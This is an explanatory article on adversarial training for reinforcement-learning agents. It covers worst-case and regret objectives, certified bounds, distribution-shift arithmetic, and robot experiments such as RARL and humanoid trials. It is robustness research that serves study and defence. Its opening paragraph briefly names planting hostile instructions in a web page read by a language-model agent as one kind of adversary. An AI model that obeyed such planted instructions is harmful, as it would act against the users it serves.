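# What adversarial training of reinforcement-learning agents guarantees beyond its training inputs

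## How adversarial training works and what a guarantee would cover

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system more reliable by training it on conditions that an adversary has chosen to make it fail. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the adversary may push a simulated robot, play Go against a Go program, lay out a maze, or plant hostile instructions in a web page that a language-model agent reads. Engineers use adversarial training because they cannot train an agent on everything it will meet later, so much of the method's value depends on how the agent behaves in conditions the adversary never produced.

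The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment: a physics simulator, a board game, a web browser. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. The rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it, often with later rewards discounted:

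$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_{t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Episodes usually involve some chance, so learning algorithms try to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes.

A walking robot may have to cross carpet or ice, with a light or heavy load. Each combination of surface and load is a condition. The training distribution describes how often each condition occurs in training, and the deployment distribution describes how often it occurs in use. The support of a distribution is the set of conditions with nonzero probability. Deployment nearly always differs from training to some degree, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists adversarial training among the methods that address this by expanding the training distribution.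 Domain randomisation, the main alternative, draws conditions at random from a fixed distribution, without an adversary.

### The training loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version of the loop that later work on simulated robots builds on. Their method trains two policies. One moves the robot, and the other applies forces to chosen points on its body, such as the feet of a walking figure. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so whatever one gains the other loses. From random starting parameters, the loop runs as follows:

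1. Freeze the agent, so that its policy stays the same while the adversary learns.
2. Search for conditions that hurt it. The adversary tries out pushes, and the learning algorithm reinforces those that lower the agent's return.
3. Freeze the adversary and train the agent under the pushes that the adversary now produces.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the policies settle or the computing budget runs out.

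(Pinto and colleagues give the agent the first turn, which makes no difference after the opening round.) Only the search in step 2 varies much between applications. A program can follow gradients to find a harmful change to an image, or sample thousands of maze layouts and keep those on which the agent does worst. People can also search by hand.

The repetition matters because an agent that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's habits. Repetition does not guarantee that the process settles, however. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) cites an old result about a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which players who keep switching to the best reply to their opponent's last strategy can cycle forever. An agent can likewise correct one weakness and reopen another.

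Before training, the designer must decide what the adversary may do. Pinto and colleagues fix the points where it can push and the largest force it can use. At zero strength the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. At very high strength training becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the agent can never do its task. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses the same difficulty by rewarding the adversary for the damage it does relative to the squared size of its disturbance, so using more force does not by itself earn a higher reward. The adversary's set is all the conditions it is allowed and able to choose. Every guarantee discussed below is relative to that set or to a distribution over conditions.

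### Average return, worst-case return and worst-case regret

Write $V(\pi,\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in condition $\theta$, $P$ for a fixed training distribution and $\Theta$ for the adversary's set. Ordinary training, including domain randomisation, looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

Minimax training in its plainest form looks for the policy whose worst return is highest:

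$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ V(\pi,\theta)$$

Regret is the return the best policy would have got in a condition, minus the return the agent got. Minimax-regret training makes the largest such shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

These objectives can favour different policies. For example, suppose a delivery robot works on three floor plans and has three policies to choose from. On the blocked plan, the destination is behind a locked door, so the highest return any policy can get is 0.1, by staying at the charger.

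| Policy | Open plan (98% of training) | Cluttered plan (1%) | Blocked plan (1%) | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fast policy has the highest average return even though it fails on every cluttered floor, because cluttered floors are rare in training. The idle policy never delivers anything, and it has the highest worst-case return only because delivery is impossible on one floor. The careful policy has the lowest worst-case regret.

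Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect the three objectives to older rules for decisions under ignorance: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat all possibilities as equally likely), Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret. They also show that impossible conditions cause trouble in practice. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. When they let such an adversary twist the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, and removed the limits on its strength after 300 rounds of training, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

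Regret avoids this problem, but the best achievable return in a condition is usually unknown, so a program has to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent to do this. Low regret is also compatible with bad outcomes. The careful robot gets nothing on the blocked floor, yet its regret there is only 0.1. If even the best policy would cause an accident, a bound on regret does not rule the accident out.

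### What a worst-case bound covers

After training, any condition falls into one of three groups. The first contains conditions the agent trained on because the adversary produced them, along with nearly identical ones. The second contains the remaining conditions in the adversary's set, such as a permitted push in a direction the adversary never tried. The third contains conditions outside that set, such as a heavier body when the adversary can only push.

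Vinitsky and colleagues trained several agent–adversary pairs from different random starting points, then swapped the adversaries. Each adversary could add its own action to the agent's, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from the other runs, although every adversary obeyed the same limits. A high score at the end of training therefore showed little more than that the agent could beat one opponent. To test conditions beyond those the adversaries could create, the researchers also changed the robots' mass and friction, which small additions to the agent's actions mostly cannot imitate.

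A true worst-case bound would remove the difference between conditions that the adversary produced and those that it merely could have produced. Let the loss $\ell(\theta)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the finished agent does in condition $\theta$, for instance its probability of falling over. Suppose somebody has proved that $\ell(\theta)\le u$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Then for any distribution $Q$ whose conditions all lie in $\Theta$,

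$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\ell(\theta)]=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}Q(\theta)\,\ell(\theta)\ \le\ u\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}Q(\theta)=u,$$

since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. (For continuous conditions an integral replaces the sum.) The designer does not need to know $Q$, and this is the great attraction of worst-case guarantees. Heavy winds may turn out to be ten times as common as anyone expected, and the bound still holds as long as the adversary was allowed to blow that hard. The same argument works for regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a guarantee of this kind for any change of distribution "within the specified level space", a level being one fully specified version of an environment, such as a single maze.

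The inequality has no term for conditions outside $\Theta$. If $\Theta$ includes no loads, two worlds could agree on every condition in it even though the robot always falls under a 20-kilogram load in one and never does in the other. The same proof would be valid in both worlds, so it cannot help anyone find out which one is real.

The training loop does not guarantee such a bound by itself. A global Nash equilibrium would, meaning a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by switching to any other policy. Vinitsky and colleagues write that an equilibrium gives a worst-case bound "under the specified set of perturbations". Dennis and colleagues prove that their agent has a minimax-regret policy if all the learners reach equilibrium and the adversary's side is playing its best possible reply, but they add that learning with several agents may not converge. At equilibrium, the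 adversary stops finding ways to lower the agent's return, but this also happens when the adversary gets stuck, so the two cases look the same from inside the training loop.

### Why a failed search is weaker than a proof

Suppose the search in step 2 ends with $\hat\theta$, the most damaging condition it could find, and suppose a separate mathematical argument gives a number $U$ that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the set. Then

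$$\ell(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ell(\theta)\ \le\ U.$$

Searching for harmful inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so ruling out a disaster requires a proof of an upper bound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) derives such a bound for image classifiers when the adversary may change every pixel by a small amount. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, but the upper bound can be computed efficiently for a small network with one hidden layer. The paper's network for recognising handwritten digits misread 4.2% of ordinary test images. Its certificate gave a modest guarantee that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, including attacks not yet invented, could push the error above 35%.

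Adversarial training minimises the loss that the search finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The optimiser can reduce this loss by making the network safer, or by moving the network to a region where the search works badly and the bound is loose. A lower training loss doesn't show which has happened. Several early defences for image classifiers reduced it in the second way, and stronger attacks soon broke them.

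Reinforcement learning makes the search even harder, because the attacker is often itself a learning agent that needs tuning. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested simulated robots against attackers that learn to falsify what the robot observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one kind of agent often produced weak ones against another, so an agent could look robust only because nobody had tried the right settings. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, while earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. Failing to find a damaging attack is more convincing after that many attempts, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

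*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) examines how much a standard test can miss. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training images a wrong label, choosing images where they expected the classifier to be weak, and then trained the network adversarially. A standard attack succeeded on 36.8% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Among the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned, a small change restored the original label in 91.1% of cases. The two rates are not fully comparable, because pushing an image back towards its true label may be easier than pushing it away, since similar images nearby carry the true label. Even so, the network had weak spots that the standard score did not reveal. Jung and Szyller also point out that one counterexample refutes a certificate but not a claim such as "90% robust accuracy",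 which already allows for failures.

If 3,000 conditions drawn independently from a fixed distribution produce no failure, the failure rate under that distribution is below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The worst loss over the set could still be 1, under conditions that random draws almost never reach. Most certificates cover only one given input at a time, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) explains, and the faster certification methods sometimes fail to certify an input that no attack could break.

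### Carrying a measured loss over to deployment

Most real agents come with no worst-case proof. What their designers have is a low average loss under some training distribution, and they want to know what this implies for a different distribution in deployment. Write $p$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the deployment distribution and $S$ for the support of $p$. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that no condition in $S$ is more than $W$ times as probable in deployment as in training, so that $q(\theta)\le W\,p(\theta)$. Split the deployment loss into the part inside the support and the part outside:

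$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\sum_{\theta\in S}q(\theta)\,\ell(\theta)+\sum_{\theta\notin S}q(\theta)\,\ell(\theta)$$

Inside $S$, replace $q(\theta)$ by the larger number $W\,p(\theta)$. Outside, replace the loss by 1, the most it can be. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\ \le\ W\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]+q(\theta\notin S).$$

The deployment loss is at most $W$ times the training loss, plus the probability that deployment brings a condition that had zero probability in training. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove a more general version that weights each condition by its own ratio and treats regions of very low training density as if they had zero density.

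Suppose an agent fails once in a thousand training episodes, so its training loss is 0.001. If $W$ is 20 and 3% of deployment falls outside the support, the bound is $20\times0.001+0.03=0.05$, fifty times the training loss. Those three numbers alone don't justify a tighter bound, because the deployment loss can be exactly 0.05. This happens if all the training failures come from one type of condition, with probability 0.001 in training and 0.02 in deployment, and the agent always fails both in that condition and outside the support.

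More training reduces only part of this bound. Halving the training loss lowers the bound to 0.04, and eliminating the training loss lowers it to 0.03. A worst-case proof would make $W$ irrelevant. With a proof that the loss never exceeds 0.001 anywhere in the adversary's set, and 3% of deployment outside that set, the bound becomes $0.97\times0.001+0.03$, or about 0.031. Both calculations still include the 0.03 outside term. When training and deployment have no conditions in common, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

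The arithmetic assumes that the training loss is the loss of the finished policy under one fixed distribution. The distribution changes from round to round in the adversarial loop, so scores logged during training can't be used, and the agent has to be frozen and measured again. The arithmetic also assumes that the condition determines the loss, meaning that the same agent in the same condition fails equally often in training and in use. The description of the condition must therefore include anything the agent can observe and react to. If the real camera gives every picture a tint that the simulator lacked, and the policy reacts to the tint, then every real scene is a new condition and the outside probability is 100%.

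$W$ depends on deployment, so training data alone cannot confirm it. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) notes that a limit on the ratio between two distributions is a common assumption in statistics. Even a correct limit may provide too little information. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer a minimum share of the questions they receive while keeping their error rate low. They prove that a method given only the limit on the ratio cannot match the guarantees available to one given the ratio for each condition, no matter how many samples it uses. Guarantees that rest on a distance between distributions, or that allow for events of unknown frequency, need different assumptions.

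### Adversarial cases that deployment hardly contains

An adversary is rewarded for picking conditions that hurt the agent, regardless of how often they occur in the world. Dennis and colleagues found that their adversary built corridor-like patterns of walls that random placement would be very unlikely to create. In most of the tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-seeking adversaries picked certain rare, revealing levels far more often than the underlying distribution did. This makes adversaries useful, because a rare condition that exposes a fault would otherwise hardly affect training. It also means that the conditions an adversary picks most often may be rare in deployment or never occur there.

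Training mostly on rare cases weakens the guarantee for common ones. Suppose the adversary fills 99% of training with cases that make up 0.1% of deployment. Everyday conditions then have probability 0.999 in deployment and 0.01 in training, so $W$ is at least about 100, and a training loss of 0.001 guarantees no better than about 0.1 in deployment. An agent could neglect everyday conditions with little effect on its training score. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while the adversary supplies a crosswind. If the wind at each spot always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean into it. It keeps leaning after the adversary is removed and may become unstable.

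Mixing ordinary cases back into training largely fixes this. If a share $\lambda$ of training comes from the deployment distribution itself, then $p(\theta)\ge\lambda\,q(\theta)$ for every condition, so $W$ is at most $1/\lambda$ and no deployment condition lies outside the training support. If that share is half, a training loss of 0.001 guarantees a deployment loss of at most 0.002. However, the designer must be able to sample from deployment in advance, and people often use adversarial training because they cannot.

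Outside the support, a network can succeed only by generalising, meaning extending what it learned to inputs unlike those it trained on. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the training data cannot determine how a network will generalise. Points in the upper half of a square have the correct label 1, and points in the lower half have the correct label 0. All training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. The rule "label 1 if the point is in the upper half" fits them perfectly, but so does "label 1 if the point is in the left half", which is wrong everywhere in the other two quadrants. More data from the training quadrants would not distinguish the two rules, and which one a network learns depends on its architecture and how its training proceeds.

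Networks often generalise well beyond their training data. Johansson and colleagues cite a standard test in which a network learns from plain images of handwritten digits and then has to identify digits laid over colour photographs, images that have zero probability under the training distribution. Earlier work had reached more than 55% accuracy without training on the new images, compared with 10% for guessing and over 95% after training on labelled examples of them.

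For robots, there is a physical reason to hope for something similar. Pinto and colleagues treat a change in the environment as an extra force, so higher friction resembles a push against the direction of motion at the point of contact. If the adversary could have applied that force, the new condition is effectively among the disturbances it was allowed. Otherwise, robustness again depends on how the network generalizes. Lee and Lee trained a controller only against pushes, then changed the system's masses, which had stayed fixed in training. On a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared in eight of nine combinations of masses, and also under a push stronger than the adversary had been allowed. Its advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum. They state that their training objective does not formally guarantee robustness.

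## Simulated robots trained against disturbing forces

The idea that a changed environment amounts to an extra force comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose mathematical models are slightly wrong. In H-infinity control, one of its methods, engineers look for the controller that performs best against an imagined opponent who picks the most harmful disturbances. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied this approach to reinforcement learning in 2005. Pinto and colleagues used neural networks for both the controller and the opponent, and their method, usually called RARL, became a common baseline for later work.

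### Where the adversary pushes

Pinto and colleagues worked with five simulated machines: a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with one front leg and one back leg. The adversary pushes the pole and the swimmer at their centres, the hopper and the walker at the feet, and the half-cheetah at the torso and both feet. At each step, the agent and the adversary see the same state and act simultaneously. In theory, the highest return the agent can secure equals the lowest return the adversary can hold it to, and this return is the value of the game. Computing that value takes time exponential in the number of possible actions, so the researchers train the two networks in turns instead.

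"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 agents for each simulated robot from different random starting points and compared them with agents trained without an adversary. When tested without disturbing forces, the best adversarially trained half-cheetah had a return of 5,444, against 5,093 for the best one trained without an adversary. For the walker, the returns were 5,854 and 5,418. Adversarial training lowered the best return by about 1% for the hopper and the swimmer, and made no difference for the pole-balancing task.

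In training, the torso had a mass of 3.53 kg on the hopper and the walker and 6.36 kg on the half-cheetah, the pole had a mass of 4.89 kg, and friction stayed at its standard value. Pinto and colleagues then measured the agents' average return at other masses and friction levels. The adversarially trained agents kept more of their return as the mass moved away from its training value, and the ordinary agents lost much of theirs when friction changed. When mass and friction varied together, on the hopper and the half-cheetah, adversarial training gave the higher return for most combinations. However, the ordinary agents had trained with only one mass and one friction level, so the comparison doesn't show whether training against an adversary works better than training with randomly varied physics.

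### When changed physics equals a permitted push

For mass, Newton's second law makes the extra-force claim precise. Suppose a body of mass $m$ has acceleration $a$ under gravity $g$ and other forces $F$, so that $ma=F+mg$. If the mass rises by $\Delta m$, the law becomes $(m+\Delta m)a=F+(m+\Delta m)g$, which rearranges to

$$ma=F+mg+\Delta m\,(g-a).$$

A body with added mass $\Delta m$ moves exactly as the original would under an extra force of $\Delta m\,(g-a)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $a$ is the body's own acceleration. If the hopper's torso becomes 50% heavier, this force is about 17 newtons while the hopper stands still, more when it launches itself upwards, and zero in free fall.

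To imitate the heavier torso, an adversary has to push on the torso, push hard enough, and vary the force with the acceleration. Varying the force correctly is difficult because the acceleration depends on the agent's action at that moment, and the adversary has to choose its push without seeing that action. The half-cheetah's adversary can push on the torso, but the adversaries of the hopper and the walker can push only on the feet, which generally cannot reproduce the effect of added torso weight. The hopper and walker agents still coped better with changed torso masses. This must be generalisation, because a proof about the permitted pushes would not have covered the change in mass.

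The hopper's and walker's adversaries can imitate sliding friction better, because they push on the foot, where friction acts. Pinto and colleagues found that the hopper's adversary had learned to lift the foot against gravity while it touched the ground, which reduces friction. Static friction is harder to imitate, because it matches whatever force is needed to prevent a slip, up to a limit.

Even a perfect imitation only places the new condition in the adversary's set. For a worst-case bound, training must also reach an equilibrium.

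### The linear case, where the guarantee is exact

Both conditions can hold when the system is linear and the costs are quadratic. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-dimensional example:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the desired state, $u$ the agent's action and $w$ the adversary's. Left alone, the error grows 2.7-fold at every step. The agent tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the total

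$$\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2\big).$$

The last term charges the adversary for the force it uses, in place of a hard limit. Each player multiplies the current error by a fixed number, so that $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$. The equilibrium lies at $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$, and the total there works out at about $34.0\,x_0^2$. If the agent keeps its equilibrium rule, no disturbance can push the total higher, so every possible sequence of disturbances satisfies

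$$\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2\big)\ \le\ 34.0\,x_0^2+2.0736\sum_t w_t^2.$$

Suppose the model was wrong and the true coefficient is $2.7+d$. The additional $d\,x_t$ is what a disturbance $w_t=-(d/0.15)\,x_t$ would have produced, so the inequality applies to it. The left side is about $31.2\sum x_t^2$, because $u_t$ is about $5.50\,x_t$, and the disturbance term on the right is $92.2\,d^2\sum x_t^2$. If $d$ is between $-0.58$ and $0.58$, the left side is larger than the disturbance term, so $\sum x_t^2$ must be finite and the error dies away. (The inequality also holds when the sums stop at any step, so the argument doesn't assume in advance that they are finite.) This proves that the controller works for every coefficient from 2.12 to 3.28, even one that changes from step to step, without training on any of them. Above 3.28 the proof doesn't apply, although this controller works for coefficients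 up to about 3.47.

Reaching the equilibrium by taking turns is another matter. Zhang, Hu and Başar start the agent at $K=-4.6$, which shrinks the error to 63% of its size at each step when nobody interferes. For a fixed $L$ the total is then

$$\frac{22.16-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(0.63+0.15\,L)^2}\;x_0^2.$$

As $L$ approaches 2.47, the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays positive, so the adversary's payoff grows without limit and its learning steps lead directly to an unstable system. The agent's starting rule was stable without an adversary, but it could not withstand the adversary's best reply.

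An agent that starts at $K=-6.6$ can withstand the adversary, which settles at $L\approx-2.56$. When the agent then takes its turn, the adversary's rule is fixed and applies force in proportion to the error. The objective counts that force in the agent's favour, so the agent can lower the objective without limit by letting the error persist. The agent therefore drifts into instability, even with very small steps.

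Zhang, Hu and Başar fix the procedure by letting the adversary find its best reply after each small update to the agent. They prove that if the agent starts with a rule that withstands the worst disturbance, its rule will continue to do so throughout training and converge to the equilibrium. The proof depends on the fact that, in the linear-quadratic game, any point where both players' gradients are zero is an equilibrium. Neural-network policies for a hopper lack this guarantee, and their training can stop at a policy that performs well against only one opponent.

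### Swapping the adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues found this failure in their swap test of agents trained against one adversary. Their remedy is to train against several adversaries that start from different random parameters and obey the same limit. Each episode uses one adversary, chosen at random, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The total amount of training stays the same.

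A single adversary network tends to push one way in any given state, so the agent learns to lean against that push. If the network pushes at random instead, the pushes cancel out over time, and the agent never faces a strong, steady push from an unknown direction. Drawing an opponent at the start of each episode exposes the agent to that kind of push.

In the swap test, every agent played 20 episodes against the adversaries from each training run. Agents trained against three adversaries did about as well against adversaries from other runs as against their own. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that weak adversaries could produce the same result, so they also tested the agents on changed physics. They gave some body parts, and sometimes the floor, the highest friction in a range and the rest the lowest, in eight combinations per robot. The table shows average returns over ten training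 runs. The randomised agents trained with mass and friction drawn from the same range.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Agents trained against three adversaries outscored those trained against one on every robot, but their averages make them look more reliable than they are. On five of the hopper's eight tests, the agents trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240. On the other three they scored about 600, hardly better than the 550 or so of agents trained without any adversary. The randomised hopper scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. Its average is almost the same, but its worst result is more than twice as good, so it is clearly the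 better choice for someone who wants a guarantee.

Domain randomisation also failed on the half-cheetah when friction varied between 0.1 and 0.9 of its normal value, because the agent specialised in slippery conditions at the expense of others. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, it became the most robust agent of all. Domain randomisation therefore requires the designer to choose ranges well, and Vinitsky and colleagues consider it an advantage of adversarial training that it doesn't require this choice. The advantage is limited, because the researchers chose the training settings for every method by its score on a separate set of changed masses and frictions, so the adversarially trained agents also benefited from advance knowledge of what would change.

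On that separate set, training against a single adversary lowered the hopper's return by 7%, whereas Pinto and colleagues reported gains. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Pinto's adversary pushed the robot at hand-picked points, while their own adversaries act only through the robot's motors.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, returned to pushes at chosen points but used a harder test. They froze each trained agent and trained new adversaries against it, repeating this ten times. On a scale where higher is better, the hopper scored 0.42 without adversarial training, 0.54 after training against one adversary and 0.70 after training against a population. Neither version helped the walker, which scored 0.36, 0.34 and 0.34 respectively. Their method keeps a group of adversaries but trains the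 agent only against the few that currently hurt its performance most. It scored 0.84 on the hopper and 0.68 on the walker.

Dong and colleagues also explain that training against a group of adversaries instead of one helps the search for the best worst-case policy but doesn't change what that policy is. If every permitted adversary has a counterpart in the group that affects any agent's return almost equally, then the group's worst member is almost as damaging as the worst permitted adversary. They conclude that a modest number of adversaries is enough. However, their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a group, and they concede that checking whether a real group meets the condition is intractable.

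### Letting the adversary set the physics

A designer can also let the adversary choose masses and friction directly, so that its options include the test conditions. The agent may still not learn to handle them. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a greedy adversary that quickly settled on a small mass for the pole and never changed it. The agent learned to balance that pole but did badly with poles of other masses.

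*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) adapts RARL in this way, predicts that it will be unstable because each network learns while the other keeps changing, and proposes a different minimax algorithm, M2TD3. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), RARL's worst-case score on one version of the ant task was −1.77, compared with 1.64 for domain randomisation and 4.13 for M2TD3. The benchmark *RRLS* (2024) also found, to its authors' surprise, that domain randomisation had better worst-case results than RARL on all but three robots. M2TD3's strong scores suggest that the worst-case objective is sound but that RARL's training method often fails to achieve it.

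Physical limits still constrain better algorithms. The agent in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matched or beat its competitors across changed versions of two balancing tasks, except when the cart became much heavier, where its performance declined along with that of most other agents.

### How strong the adversary should be

A larger force limit lets the adversary create more conditions, so a guarantee covering them all would be stronger, but training restricts how high the limit can go. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from a violent disturbance. On the bridge the same disturbance makes crossing impossible for any policy, and if the bridge is the only route, the agent no longer gets rewards from which to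 learn. The agent learns almost nothing on open ground from a disturbance mild enough for the bridge, so no single strength suits both places.

Their solution is to let the strength vary with the situation. Let $Q_{\text{free}}$ be the best achievable return from the current situation without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return under the worst permitted attack. An attack is acceptable if a policy adapted to it could still get at least

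$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{free}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the two returns are 100 and 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 60 within reach. The adversary then uses the strongest attack that passes this test, which is weak on the bridge and strong elsewhere. Nobody knows the best achievable returns for a complex robot, so a neural network estimates them from a slightly older copy of the agent. The promise that the task stays solvable is therefore only approximate in practice.

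Schott and colleagues tested the method on the half-cheetah with attacks on its observations, and left attacks on forces and masses for later work. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and noticeably worse at both weaker and stronger ones. Training against strong attacks doesn't prepare an agent for weak ones because an adversary that gains from using its full strength always does so, even though it could push gently, and the agent never trains against weak attacks. Training with randomly drawn strengths gave broader robustness, and the adaptive method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still, both with and without attacks.

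Limiting attacks to keep the task solvable also has a drawback. Schott and colleagues prove that if the worst attack can destroy all reward everywhere, the acceptable attacks don't change the original ranking of actions. The agent then learns to recover from disturbances on the risky route but has no reason to take a safer one. It learns to take the safer route only when the acceptable attacks do more damage in some places than in others.

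The right adversary strength also differs between robots. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) let an adversary shift the robot's next state by a small distance and looked for a single limit on that distance that would work for every robot. The limit they chose made the hopper, the walker and the ant more robust to changed mass and friction, but not the half-cheetah or a simulated humanoid. They suggest using the largest limit that does not noticeably reduce the return in the ordinary environment, which a designer can check without knowing the deployment conditions. On the half-cheetah and the humanoid, this rule yields an agent much like one trained without an adversary. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, when a system is difficult to stabilise, learning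 to topple it is easier than learning to control it, which probably explains why some robots are harder to train this way.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) observes that most methods assume the set of conditions available to the adversary is well chosen. Its method aims to produce a good agent even when that set includes unrealistically hard conditions.

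### Humanoid robots outside the simulator

Real robots are a demanding test because no simulator reproduces them exactly. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary falsifies the robot's sensor readings and map of the ground, and alters its motor commands and joint torques, rather than pushing it from outside. The adversary is penalized for each attack, so it learns to wait for moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the first step onto a staircase. For comparison, they trained a second controller with random disturbances of the same kinds and maximum size.

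In simulation, random disturbances hardly separated the two controllers, which succeeded in 94.4% and 97.4% of trials. Under the learned attacker the randomised controller never succeeded, while the adversarially trained one succeeded in 95.7% of trials. The swap tests are a reason not to read too much into success against one attacker. The trials on the real robot are better evidence, since nobody designed the ground to suit either controller. Each controller made 20 attempts per surface:

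| Surface | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all surfaces, the randomised controller succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts and the adversarially trained controller in 90. The difference on grass alone could be chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. Many of the randomised controller's falls happened at thin ridges between sections of terrain, which the robot's laser scanner tended to miss. An adversary that falsifies the ground map creates similar errors, so this improvement may come from conditions close to those the adversary could create, though sand that gives way underfoot is less like them.

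Attack strength mattered here too. Zhang, Cao and colleagues increased it through four levels, then tested the controllers in simulation without any disturbance. Controllers trained against an adversary that attacked at every step became overcautious and ended up performing worse than the randomised controller. Those trained against the selective adversary lost performance more slowly as attacks grew stronger.

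Humanoid robots can also learn to withstand disturbances without a learned adversary. The robot in *Booster Gym* (2025) was trained with basic reinforcement learning in carefully varied simulations. When a 10 kg weight dropped from a metre away struck it, it regained its balance within a few steps. *ADAPT* (2026) gives the controller an estimate of the outside force acting on the robot. The controller was trained with forces of up to 40 newtons and tested with forces of up to 60. It outperformed a controller with the same network design and training but no such estimate, both within the trained range and beyond it. Because both controllers had trained on the same forces, the advantage at 60 newtons came from the force estimate rather than from a wider range of training conditions.

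## Agents trained against small changes to what they observe

A disturbing force moves the robot itself, whereas a faulty or hacked sensor changes only the reading that the robot's policy receives. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this second situation as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$. The adversary picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, and the agent chooses its action as if the false state were the true one. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state. For example, a car with a GPS error of a few metres steers by the false position, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position.

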